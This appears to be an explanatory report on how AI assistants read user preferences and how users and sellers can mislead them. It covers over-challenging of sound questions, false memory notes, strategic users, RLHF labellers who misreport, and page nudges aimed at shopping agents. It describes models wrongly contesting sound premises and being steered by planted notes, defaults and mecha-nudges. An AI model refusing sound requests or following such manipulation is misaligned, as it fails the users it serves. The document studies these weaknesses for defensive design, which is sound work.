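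By this measure, simply answering the question was the best method because of how the questions are weighted. Each point lost on ordinary questions has to be offset by 0.87 / 0.13 = 6.7 points gained on the others, and a scale from 1 to 5 allows a gain of at most 4.

The fact-check was the weak step. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, presuppositions they already knew to be true or false. In questions built from a knowledge base, it judged 94 percent of the false ones correctly but only 76 percent of the true ones. In questions about cancer, it judged 96 percent of the false ones correctly and 31 percent of the true ones. Suppose an assistant as accurate as Gemini was on the knowledge-base questions receives 1,000 questions with one presupposition each, 130 of them false. It would correctly challenge 122 and wrongly challenge about 206 of the other 870, so most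 of its challenges would be mistaken. Errors are more likely when a question has several presuppositions. If three are true and the checks are independent, the assistant would accept all three only 44 percent of the time.

The design of the check may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues found that the models tended to reject whatever they couldn't verify, and the instructions allowed only two verdicts, "true" or "false". An obvious improvement to try is adding a third, "could not confirm". In those cases, the assistant would answer the question and mention the assumption it relied on.

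The overall score also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. That is reasonable for trivia but not for questions about drug doses, where an uncorrected error may do far more harm than an unnecessary objection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false presuppositions may be more common in fields like medicine and law, and an estimate from 100 questions is rough in any case. A designer should therefore set the threshold for challenging a user separately for each kind of request, based on the harm each mistake would cause.

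Telling a model to be more critical doesn't solve the problem. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B contested 74 percent of false presuppositions when prompted to challenge them, but it also contested 57 percent of sound questions. In one case, it denied that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen 2.5 7B contested 76 percent of false presuppositions and 78 percent of sound questions, so the instruction made it disagree more without making it better at telling them apart.

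Using the critical prompt selectively worked better. The researchers trained a probe (a small classifier) to pick out doubtful questions, and used the prompt only on the 35 percent it ranked as most doubtful. Llama then contested 42 percent of false presuppositions and 14 percent of sound questions. When the same number of questions was chosen at random, the figures were 26 and 20 percent. Compared with using the prompt on every question, the selective method loses many correct challenges but greatly reduces wrong ones.

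Some models rarely object when they shouldn't. *RPCBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 400 pairs of recommendation requests, with the requests in each pair differing only in whether a premise was faulty. The models wrongly challenged 0.55 percent of the sound requests and caught 49 percent of the faulty ones. Models with results like these have plenty of room to challenge more, but a model already running an aggressive checking procedure may need to challenge less.

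An evaluator can tell which case applies only by testing sound and faulty requests together. Matched pairs are the best way, because a model that objects to everything will fail the sound request in each pair. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test for models that discuss images over several turns, also counts corrections of both sound and false premises. However, its first three turns are always sound and the false premises begin at the fourth, so it can miss a model that starts objecting to everything after it catches the first false premise.

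### Summaries and stored preferences

When an assistant stores a guess about its user as a note, it takes that guess for granted in later conversations. The note "wants the premium plan" leaves out that the evidence was a one-word answer about billing. The assistant starts the next session from the note, and the user may not see it or may not object if she does.

Models may also trust such notes too much. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reports that a one-line note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned 45 to 88 percent of correct answers to trivia questions in seven of eight models. In most models, a user's claim to be an expert had less effect than the note. Removing the internal signal associated with trusting a source left most of the tendency to agree with users in place, so developers can't assume that a model trained not to give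 in to users will also resist a bad note.

Kumar and Chopra used trivia rather than stored preferences, so their study is only indirect evidence about memory. But when they varied the wording of the notes for five models, hedged notes misled the models least and notes labeled "verified" misled them most. It therefore seems sensible for an assistant to store "may prefer short emails (asked once)" and avoid labels like "confirmed preference".

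The basic check is that every entry about what a user prefers should point to something she said or did. Some examples show what this catches:

| Stored entry | What it points to | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers flashy peanut packs | Three purchases, with no record that she saw the plain pack | Store the purchases and the options displayed, and remove the preference |
| Wants the premium plan | "Monthly", in reply to a question that presumed the plan | Remove it and ask which plan she wants |
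| Is a vegan | "Suppose I were vegan", in a question about menus | Remove it, since she assumed this only for the sake of the question |
| Wants short answers | "Shorter, please", about one email | Keep it, but limit it to emails |
| Likes a formal tone | An earlier summary by the assistant | Trace the summary to her own words, or remove the entry |

The last row matters most in a long-running memory. If an assistant can cite its own summaries, several entries can appear to confirm one wrong guess. Each chain of references therefore has to end in the user's own words or actions, stored with the question she was answering, because an answer like "monthly" means little without it. This takes storage and keeps more of the user's conversations, which she may not want.

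A program can check that each pointer leads to a real message from the user. Judging whether the message supports the entry takes a person, or another model that is given only the message and the entry. Like fact-checking in general, this second check can wrongly reject sound entries, so the evaluator should include some entries known to be sound and count how many the checker rejects.

The designer can also plant false entries in test accounts, much as Wu swapped choices, and record how often the assistant notices that nothing in the history supports them. Some tests should use a history that contains only the user's choices, because DeepSeek-R1 began to accept false descriptions of its own choices under that condition.

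## Allowing for people who shape their signals

The earlier sections assumed that a user's signals were honest, even when they were hard to interpret. But people who know that someone will draw conclusions from their behaviour can change it to influence those conclusions. House buyers pretend not to care much about a house they love. A shopper who suspects that a shop uses her purchase history to set prices has a reason not to buy her favourite peanuts every week.

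People have a reason to shape their signals only if the observer's conclusions affect them. *Theory of Mind*, a paper on how people model one another, explains that if one party's actions can't affect another, the second can ignore what the first believes. Deception also requires the two parties' interests to conflict. In the earlier paperclip example, the human also chose an action for what it would convey, but she did it to inform the robot, because both wanted the same outcome.

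### A buyer and a seller

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulate what happens when interests conflict. Their game has three stages. A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller, who knows the distances but not her tastes, sees which fruit she chose and sets a price for each. The buyer must then buy one of them. If r is how much she likes a fruit, d is the distance to it and m is its price, the payoffs are

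buyer = r(first fruit) − d(first fruit) + r(second fruit) − m(second fruit)

seller = m(second fruit)

The buyer's liking for the two fruits adds up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. At the start, the seller considers every split of the buyer's liking between the fruits equally likely.

The players differ in their *theory of mind*, their model of another party's beliefs, wishes and intentions. This model is recursive when it includes the other party's model of the player. Each player assumes the other reasons exactly one level less deeply than they do.

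| Level | Player | Assumes that the other | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Doesn't matter | Takes the better deal at each stage |
| 0 | Seller | Is a level −1 buyer | Takes her first choice as a sign of her taste |
| 1 | Buyer | Is a level 0 seller | Makes her first choice partly for its effect on prices |
| 2 | Seller | Is a level 1 buyer | Discounts choices that such a buyer would make anyway |
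| 3 | Buyer | Is a level 2 seller | Looks for any remaining way to mislead him |

The level 0 seller infers the buyer's preferences in the ordinary way. If she walks 8 steps to the apple when the orange was only 2 steps away, he infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to her and prices it just below that.

A level 1 buyer can exploit this. Ignoring the random noise in the simulated choices, suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and she values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If she walks to the orange, she gains 0.5, but the seller then charges about 9 for oranges, so she gains only another 0.5 when she buys one. If she takes the apple instead, she loses 0.5. The seller can then infer only that the apple is worth at least 1 to her, and his best price for each fruit is about 5. She buys the orange at that price and gains 4.5. By hiding her taste, she gives up 1 point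 in the first stage and gains 4 more in the last.

In the simulations, the level 1 buyer took the apple regardless of her taste whenever it was within about 2 steps. At other distances she distorted her choices less. When the apple was 7 steps away, a level −1 buyer was equally likely to take either fruit if she valued the apple at 7, while the level 1 buyer was equally likely to take either only if she valued it at about 7.5. This distortion led the seller to underestimate how much she liked apples and charge her less for them.

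The level 2 seller expects the buyer to hide her taste. Taking an apple one step away is easy to fake, so he learns nothing from it and prices both fruits the same. But when she walks past a nearby orange to a distant apple, he treats this as stronger evidence that she prefers apples than a level 0 seller would, because a buyer hiding her taste would have taken the orange unless she really liked apples.

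This leaves the level 3 buyer little room to deceive, so she behaves much like the level 1 buyer, with small deceptions when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues suggest that in games like this one, the benefit of reasoning more deeply levels off.

### Measuring hiding and scepticism

The *mutual information* between the buyer's taste and her first choice measures how much, on average, the choice reveals about her taste. Suppose there is no noise. If the fruits are equally far away, a level −1 buyer takes whichever she prefers, which reveals 1 bit. If the apple is 1 step away, she takes it in 90 percent of cases, and her choice reveals 0.47 bits on average. A level 1 buyer always takes the apple in that case, so her choice reveals nothing.

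The researchers measure how much the seller's beliefs change after he sees the buyer's choice, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. A level 0 seller who sees the buyer walk 8 steps to the apple narrows his estimate of how much she likes it from a range of 10 points to a range of 2, a change of log₂(10/2) = 2.3 bits. If she takes an apple 1 step away, his beliefs change by only 0.15 bits, and a level 2 seller's don't change at all. A small change therefore doesn't prove that a seller is sceptical, since some choices give even a trusting seller little information.

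The simulated players only maximised their payoffs and were given no extra reward for hiding or doubting. The deception came from combining theory of mind with conflicting interests. The study involved no human players, and Alon and colleagues leave open how closely people would follow these strategies. They cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels.

### Why a deeper reasoner can exploit a shallower one

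A level 0 seller has hypotheses only about level −1 buyers. When he meets a level 1 buyer, all his hypotheses are false, but Bayes' rule can only divide probability among them. The buyer has a complete model of him and can use it to test each action before she acts. He could learn to model level 1 buyers, but this would make him a level 2 seller, whom a level 3 buyer can model. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains that no player in such a hierarchy can correctly model someone at a higher level, because the model would have to include the player's own reasoning, which leads to paradoxes of self-reference.

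They demonstrate the resulting weakness in a 12-round game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split it that way, and if he refuses, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender is one of three types. One makes random offers. The other two start near zero and raise their offers when he refuses, up to different limits. His best response to those two is to refuse low offers at first, but he should accept anything from a random sender, because refusing won't change the next offer.

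A deeper sender exploits this by pretending to be random. She opens with a fairly generous offer, which the two bargaining types would rarely make. Suppose she offers half, and all senders have the noise level that the paper gives for the receiver. A bargaining sender would open with this offer 0.4 percent of the time and a random one 9 percent, so the receiver's probability that she is random rises from one third to 0.91. She then cuts her offers sharply, and he keeps accepting, since a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence. She kept 40 to 70 percent more than he expected, depending on her own limit.

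The shallower player can always be misled in this way, but how much he loses depends on the game. The level 3 buyer gained little against a sceptical seller.

### Noticing behaviour that no hypothesis explains

The receiver can't work out what the sender is doing, but he can notice that she doesn't behave like any type he knows. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) builds on this idea. It starts from the IPOMDP, a standard model of agents who reason about each other under uncertainty, and adds two checks to the receiver's ordinary inference.

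The first check tests whether the offers look typical of each type. One version compresses the sequence of offers with the file-compression program gzip and compares the result with simulated sequences from that type. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to be random. The second check tests whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the range he would expect from that type.

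If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no type is left, he stops relying on his beliefs about the sender and switches to a fixed defensive policy. In this game, he refuses every further offer, so neither player earns anything more.

This reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. The sender still pretended to be random, but she had to vary her offers and give more away to avoid detection.

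Deterrence works here because the sender can predict when the receiver will stop cooperating and knows he will carry out the threat even though it costs him money. She must also lose more from his refusals than she gains by deceiving him. An assistant can rarely make such a threat to its users. If it stopped helping whenever it suspected manipulation, a manipulative user could switch to another assistant, and an honest user it wrongly suspected would lose the help she needed.

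The defensive policy can limit losses instead of threatening the other player. In a second game, where one player's gain was the other's loss, a deeper player was winning 2 points per round by seeing through a bluff. When the shallower player's checks detected unusual behaviour, he switched to the policy with the best worst-case result, and both ended up with zero. A shopping assistant could stop personalising when a user's record makes no sense, and recommend what suits most people.

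The checks can also raise false alarms. With strict settings, the receiver ruled out truly random senders and refused their money for no benefit. The risk accumulates because the checks run every round and a type that fails once is ruled out for good. If a truly random sender had an independent 5 percent chance of failing each round, the receiver would wrongly rule it out in 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent of 12-round games. The actual checks overlap from round to round, so the figure would be lower at the same error rate.

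Even against a deceptive sender, some settings of the checks left the receiver with less than half of what it earned without them, and no single setting was best against every type. As implemented, the earnings check could also react when the receiver earned more than expected, so an unusually generous partner could set it off. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each type fits, which would allow a milder response to weak evidence.

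### Labellers who misreport their preferences

Strategic behaviour can also affect RLHF, because the people who compare answers may have their own views about how the model should behave. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that learn from several labellers with the goal of maximising their average benefit. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can do better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report.

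An example adapted from the paper shows how a labeller can gain by misreporting. One labeller cares only about detail and another only about friendliness. The system picks the answer with the higher total score.

| | Fairly detailed and friendly | Very detailed, not friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Real value to the first labeller | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Real value to the second labeller | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
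| Value the first labeller claims | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after her claim | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first labeller raises her own benefit from 0.50 to 0.75 by pretending to dislike friendliness, and the second labeller's benefit falls from 0.50 to 0.

Labellers in RLHF usually compare answers without stating how strongly they feel, but they can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently, because the Boltzmann formula infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. With β at 2, a labeller who picks the detailed answer 88 percent of the time appears to value it 1 point more than the alternative. If she picks it 99 percent of the time, the estimate rises to 2.3 points.

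Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under an existing method designed for labellers with different preferences, one strategic labeller can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one labeller strongly disagrees with all the others and claims to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody. The others honestly report no preference about that feature, so nothing offsets her claim, and it can decide which policy the system learns.

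This worst case depends on how much influence an exaggerated claim can have. Suppose a system averages scores from 100 people and limits each score to between 0 and 1. One person can then move each answer's average by at most 0.01, so the chosen answer can be at most 0.02 worse than the best one. The limit doesn't remove the reason to misreport, and it protects less well if many people coordinate.

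Making a method fully strategyproof severely limits the benefit it can guarantee. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result from voting theory, implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular labeller or always choose between the same two options. The first does badly if everyone else disagrees with that labeller, and the second does badly if both options are poor. With k labellers, any strategyproof method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case.

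The proposed remedy is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. If three labellers give weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to how detailed an answer is, both the average and the median are 0.4. If the third labeller instead claims a weight of 100, the average rises to 33.5 but the median stays at 0.4.

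With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the most a labeller can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided her comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. The shortfall from the best policy is of the order

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The second term grows with the number of labellers. To double the number of labellers while keeping this term constant, a designer needs four times as many comparisons from each labeller, or eight times as many in total. This extra factor of k in the bound remains even if everyone has the same preferences.

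The guarantees also assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a policy can achieve any combination of those features within fixed limits. The second assumption fails for real answers, because adding detail usually adds length. Using the median can also give no weight to what a minority needs. If 30 of 100 people badly need image descriptions and the other 70 don't care, the average weight on descriptions is 30% of the minority's weight, but the median is zero.

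Misreporting can sometimes improve the result. In the colour example from the section on options, three of five people preferred blue to red, but adding green made red win. If those three had falsely ranked green above red, blue, the majority's favourite, would have won with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. A designer who finds strategic answers should therefore also check whether the scoring rule produces a bad result when people answer honestly.

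### Imitating a false profile

Someone can also pretend to be a different kind of person to get a better offer. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a regulator who pays people to choose greener options and offers more to those who need more persuading. A keen cyclist would get nothing for cycling, so she has a reason to look like a driver. The paper mentions evidence that some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy.

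They argue that much earlier work made this kind of deception look too easy by assuming that the regulator believes whatever profile a person declares. If the regulator learns from behaviour instead, an impostor has to make the same choices as the person she is imitating. The *cost of manipulation* is what she loses by making choices that don't suit her. The *gain from manipulation* is what she receives from better incentives.

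Suppose a cyclist values a bike trip 1 point more than a car trip, and a driver values it 1 point less. With β at 2, the cyclist rides on 88 percent of trips, for an average benefit of 0.88. If she imitates a driver, she rides on 12 percent and her benefit falls to 0.12, so she loses 0.76 per trip. Once the regulator takes her for a driver, it offers her 1 point for each bike trip. A real driver would then cycle half the time, so she does too, which gives her an average of 0.50 × 2 = 1.00. That is 0.12 more per trip than the 0.88 she got before the imitation, so she needs about six of these trips to make up for each trip she spent imitating a driver.

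If the regulator believed her when she said she was a driver, she could cycle as often as she liked. She would ride on 98 percent of trips and get an average benefit of 1.96, more than twice what she would get by being honest.

Araldo and colleagues prove that the gain from manipulation grows no faster than the square root of the number of earlier interactions, and that this limit is lower when profiles are harder to tell apart. A regulator that learns slowly is therefore harder to exploit, although it also serves honest people less precisely. But similar profiles are also easier to imitate, so profiles that are hard to tell apart don't always deter manipulation. The guarantee of deterrence can also be weak. In the cycling example, it covers only the first trip, before the regulator has learned anything.

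They also ran simulations based on travel choices in London, with incentives of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 for three profiles. Manipulation left travellers worse off when the regulator learned from their behaviour, but better off when it accepted the profiles they declared. These results need checking, because the calibrated values, as printed, give the cyclist profile the weakest preference for cycling of the three, the reverse of what the analysis assumes.

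The analysis also assumes that an impostor picks one false profile and sticks to it. A more calculating cyclist could drive until the regulator classed her as a driver, cycle and collect the money until it reclassified her as a cyclist, then start again. The researchers exclude such plans because people have limited ability to calculate, but software acting for a person might not have that limit.

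This qualifies the earlier finding that choices predict somewhat better than instructions. Choices are also harder to fake when faking them means giving up something the person wants. But the fruit buyer gave up 1 point to gain 4, so a designer has to compare what a person gives up by sending a false signal with what they could gain from it.

### What scepticism costs honest users

An assistant could protect itself by giving every signal less weight, but it would then learn less from honest users. Suppose the peanut shopper buys the flashy pack, and the assistant assumes that half of all purchases are staged and unrelated to taste. A shopper who likes flashy packs would then buy one with probability 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.69, and one who wants value would buy one with probability 0.31. With equal priors, the posterior for "likes flashy packs" falls from 0.88 to 0.69. The assistant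 still buys the right pack for an honest shopper who likes flashy ones.

If most users want value and the prior for liking flashy packs is only 0.20, the same flashy purchase raises that probability to 0.65 when the assistant trusts the signal, but only to 0.36 when it is sceptical. The sceptical assistant would then buy the plain pack, even though the shopper had honestly shown a preference for the flashy one. Scepticism harms people with unusual tastes first, because they depend most on the assistant believing their signals. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* finds a similar problem in simulations in which overly cautious players wrongly concluded that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and so lost rewards.

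An assistant should base its scepticism on what a user could gain by misleading it. If it uses her signals only to serve her, she has little reason to deceive it, and a strange purchase is more likely to be a mistake, a present or a change of taste. The risk is higher when the same signals also set her prices, decide who gets a subsidy or train a model that other people use. (Sellers who try to influence AI buyers are a separate problem, covered in the next section.)

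Changing how the signals are used is often the better remedy. If a shop can't see the assistant's record of what a shopper likes, she has no reason to falsify that record to keep prices down. The shop loses some ability to personalise its offers, but the assistant gets more accurate data than any correction could recover.

### When shaping a signal is legitimate

Users sometimes have good reasons to shape their signals, and an assistant shouldn't treat every case of this as manipulation. A buyer who hides her enthusiasm from a seller is protecting herself from a higher price. Someone buying products for a private medical condition may not want a record of it. Withholding information in these cases differs from claiming a subsidy under a false profile, which takes money meant for others, or misreporting preferences in RLHF, which can impose one person's taste on everyone.

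A user who can't easily withhold information may hide it among misleading signals, for example by buying things she doesn't want. A "don't learn from this" button would serve her better and give the assistant more accurate data. But the assistant must not draw conclusions from her pressing it, because if people use the button mainly for sensitive purchases, pressing it reveals that a purchase is sensitive.

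Teaching by example is also legitimate. Alon and colleagues note that in cooperative games, influencing another player's beliefs often means revealing information they lack. A user who wants shorter emails might cut a draft to a single line to make the point. If the assistant treats the edit as an ordinary choice of length, it will start writing one-line emails. It can instead ask whether she wants one-line emails or just shorter ones, and store the edit as a demonstration.

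An evaluator can test how well an assistant handles people who shape their signals by using simulated users whose wishes are known. Some should answer honestly, including some with unusual tastes, while others hide a preference, imitate another profile or exaggerate what they want in order to teach the assistant. The evaluator should record the assistant's errors for each group separately, because a defence against a few deceptive users can make the assistant worse for many honest ones, and an average can hide this.

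## Choosing for a user where others arrange the options

An AI agent (an assistant that acts through tools such as a web browser) often shops or makes bookings on pages that sellers design. The seller decides which product comes first, which boxes are ticked by default and which product carries a "best seller" label. Each of these is a *nudge* if it shifts choices without removing options or changing their cost much.

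A nudge matters less when the agent knows its user well. Suppose the peanut assistant buys the pack with the higher expected value, and the shopper's preferred pack is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If p is the probability that she likes flashy packs, the flashy pack has an expected value of p and the plain one 1 − p, a gap of 2p − 1. The gap is 0.76 at the posterior of 0.88 from the first section and zero at the prior of 0.50. A label that adds 0.10 to the assistant's estimate of a pack's value can change the choice only when p is between 0.45 and 0.55.

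That gap is between the assistant's estimates of the options' value. The shopper may care a great deal which pack she gets, but if the assistant doesn't know which one she prefers, it will value them equally and the label will determine its choice. Anything that keeps the posterior close to the prior, such as an unrecorded default or an unnoticed option, therefore also makes the assistant easier to nudge.

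Following a label is sensible if customers really are more satisfied with the labelled product and nothing else separates it from the alternative. A more telling test is whether agents follow nudges towards options that are worse for the user.

### Defaults and suggestions in a game with known values

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses a game in which the best choice is known. A player chooses among baskets with different numbers of each prize. If prize A is worth 20 points and prize B 10, a basket with three of A and six of B is worth 120. The numbers of prizes start out hidden, and the player usually loses 2 points for each number uncovered, so a good player uncovers only the numbers likely to affect the decision. An earlier study collected results from people playing the same game.

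The researchers tested eight models, all now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-Mini from OpenAI. One version of the game began by offering the basket with the most prizes in total as the default. People ended up with this basket 51 percent of the time when it wasn't the default and 88 percent when it was. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku took the default almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people, at 89 to 91 percent.

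Taking the default was a good strategy in this game. GPT-4o earned about 180 points with it, compared with 175 for people and 184 for perfect play. Several models relied heavily on whoever set the default, but that did them no harm here.

Suggestions were more harmful. At the start of some games, a message recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number for free. People took the suggestion 37 percent of the time, while the models took it 62 to 99 percent of the time. Without suggestions, GPT-4o matched people's 171 points. With an early suggestion, people still earned 172, but no model earned more than 159. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, most models again took it more often than people did, though Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini took it less often.

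Cherep and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. They asked the models to reason step by step, and they showed them 12 games that people had played. The example games led some models, including GPT-4o, to uncover about as many numbers as people did. Neither change removed the models' sensitivity to nudges, so a model can search for information much as a person does and still be easier to nudge than a person.

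The same sensitivity can also help. When the researchers revealed a few numbers that a model of human decision-making had selected as the most useful, o3-Mini's earnings rose from near the human level to 180 points. People given the same help earned 174.

### Labels, prices and ratings in a shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, used a more realistic setting, a test shop where a program could rewrite a page before the agent read it. The agent had two product pages open and had to put the best product in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and added one of ten short texts to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!". They tested 17 models, then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with both ratings and prices equal. Thirty people also chose from the original pairs.

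The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for five of the models and for people.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
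| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| People | 5 | 9 | – | 10 | – | – |

These results fit the calculation above. GPT-5 mostly followed the ratings when they differed and the price when only prices differed. When both were equal, the added text moved its choices by 53 points. Position also mattered more in that case. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no order preference among the original pairs, but when ratings and prices were equal, it was 47 points less likely to choose the product it saw first.

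Cherep and colleagues overstate their findings on nudges when they describe the agents as more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. In the original pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less to the added text than people did, and no people saw the matched pairs, where the models' responses were largest. The comparison is clearer for ratings, since most models followed even small differences that had no reliable effect on people.

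Some of the ten texts also described real differences, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" or a warning that the buyer couldn't return the product. The most effective text called a product the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, which would be useful information if true. The averages therefore combine reasonable and unreasonable responses. Still, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" raised the selection rate of durable goods such as mirrors and projectors by 37 points on average, although few buyers need two projectors.

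### What a user profile changes

In these experiments the agent knew nothing about its user. The researchers then gave six of the models a one-sentence profile. The effect of nudges nearly disappeared when the profile was "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts". When the profile described a user who highly values such recommendations, the agents chose the nudged product almost every time and largely ignored price and rating.

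A profile can therefore protect a user, but these agents tended to treat it as a fixed rule instead of weighing it against other factors. When told that the user was on a tight budget, they bought the cheaper product almost regardless of its rating, and the size of the price difference mattered little once one product was clearly cheaper. A user who writes "tight budget" because she wants to avoid waste could get a much worse product to save a few pence.

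A better profile would include the trade-off (for example, "will pay up to £1 more for a clearly better rating") and what to do when products are about equal. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the experiment tested only short, general profiles.

Sellers can also target the preferences in a profile. A seller that guesses many users value expert advice, for example, has a reason to add expert endorsements. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites evidence that attempts to manipulate a model's choices work better when their wording overlaps with the user's request. An assistant should therefore avoid sharing the profile with the shop, and check any claim on the page that closely resembles it.

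### Preselected products and reasoning

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as agents that click through a graphical interface: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of 3,600 agents bought six groceries for a meal with friends, choosing between two products each time. In one version of the shop, one product of each pair was already selected. In another, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

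| | Without reasoning | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

The percentages are how often agents bought the target product, averaged over the models. The nudge pointed to one product for half the agents and to the other for the rest, so an agent that always bought the same milk would match the target half the time. The agents in the first row may therefore have preferred one product, even though they bought the target 50 percent of the time. Because the targets were split evenly, the higher figures come from the nudges and not from one product being better.

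On average, reasoning made agents less likely to keep a preselected product but slightly more likely to follow the label, though the effects differed greatly between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it, so the default no longer had any visible effect. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 91 percent of the time without reasoning and 99 percent with it. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps an agent override a selection it has no reason to keep, but also leads it to give more attention to a label that looks like evidence.

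The task made both nudges easy to follow. The agents had to choose their own "preferred product" and knew nothing about what the user or her friends liked. Keeping a preselected product therefore had no disadvantage for the user that they knew of, and a claim about satisfaction was the only apparent difference in quality. The study shows how completely a page can determine an agent's choice when the agent lacks information about the user, but not how often the page would override a wish she had stated.

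Much of the same group then tested *decision models*, which pick from a list of options without generating text and are much faster and cheaper. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly adapted version of the experiment on Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI. These models kept the preselected product in 97.5 to 99.9 percent of choices and followed the satisfaction label in 75 to 96 percent. An agent can keep a preselected product by doing nothing, which may partly explain why the default was so effective. A designer who moves routine purchases to a cheaper model should therefore repeat any tests done on the old one.

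None of these experiments covers the flagship models that the large developers have released since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models differ too widely and irregularly for anyone to assume that newer ones will be more resistant.

### How the question and the shortlist affect the pick

The assistant's own instructions can also settle a close choice. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two baby names, two invented cities or two numbers, where no answer is correct. They showed each pair in both orders and worded the question 50 ways. The models, mostly chosen to keep costs down, were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B.

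The wording changed which features the models favoured. When asked which name it "would put first", the model overwhelmingly picked the one that came first in the alphabet. That is an understandable reading of the question, but other wordings had strong effects for no obvious reason. The order of the options also mattered, though how much depended on the model and the subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two baby names 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 57 percent for the other models. GPT-5 Mini picked the first of two cities only 39 percent of the time.

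If a share *s* of a model's picks go to the first option because of its position and the rest don't depend on the order, the model picks the first of two options with probability *s* + (1 − *s*) / 2. When choosing between names, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first one 82 percent of the time. That makes *s* 0.64, so position alone could account for nearly two thirds of its picks.

Problems can also arise when a model ranks a list it drew up itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its list of invented cities in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. When it later compared the cities in pairs, it consistently favoured some themes, such as mythology, over others, such as medieval trades. An assistant that shortlists hotels and then picks one could apply its own tastes at both steps, and the user would see only the result.

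Choosing between names or numbers is very different from making an ordinary purchase, where price and quality matter. But a user who asks for "a nice restaurant" leaves much of the decision to this kind of preference. The assistant can compare the options in both orders and in a few wordings, and treat them as tied if the answer changes. Each comparison then takes several times as much computation, so this makes most sense when a mistake would be serious.

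### False preferences planted in memory

Sellers can also design pages specifically for AI agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) defines a *mecha-nudge* as a change in presentation that sways agents without making the choice noticeably worse for people. A person inspecting such a page may find nothing wrong with it. Mecha-nudges differ from *prompt injection*, in which someone places text where a model will read it and follow it as an instruction.

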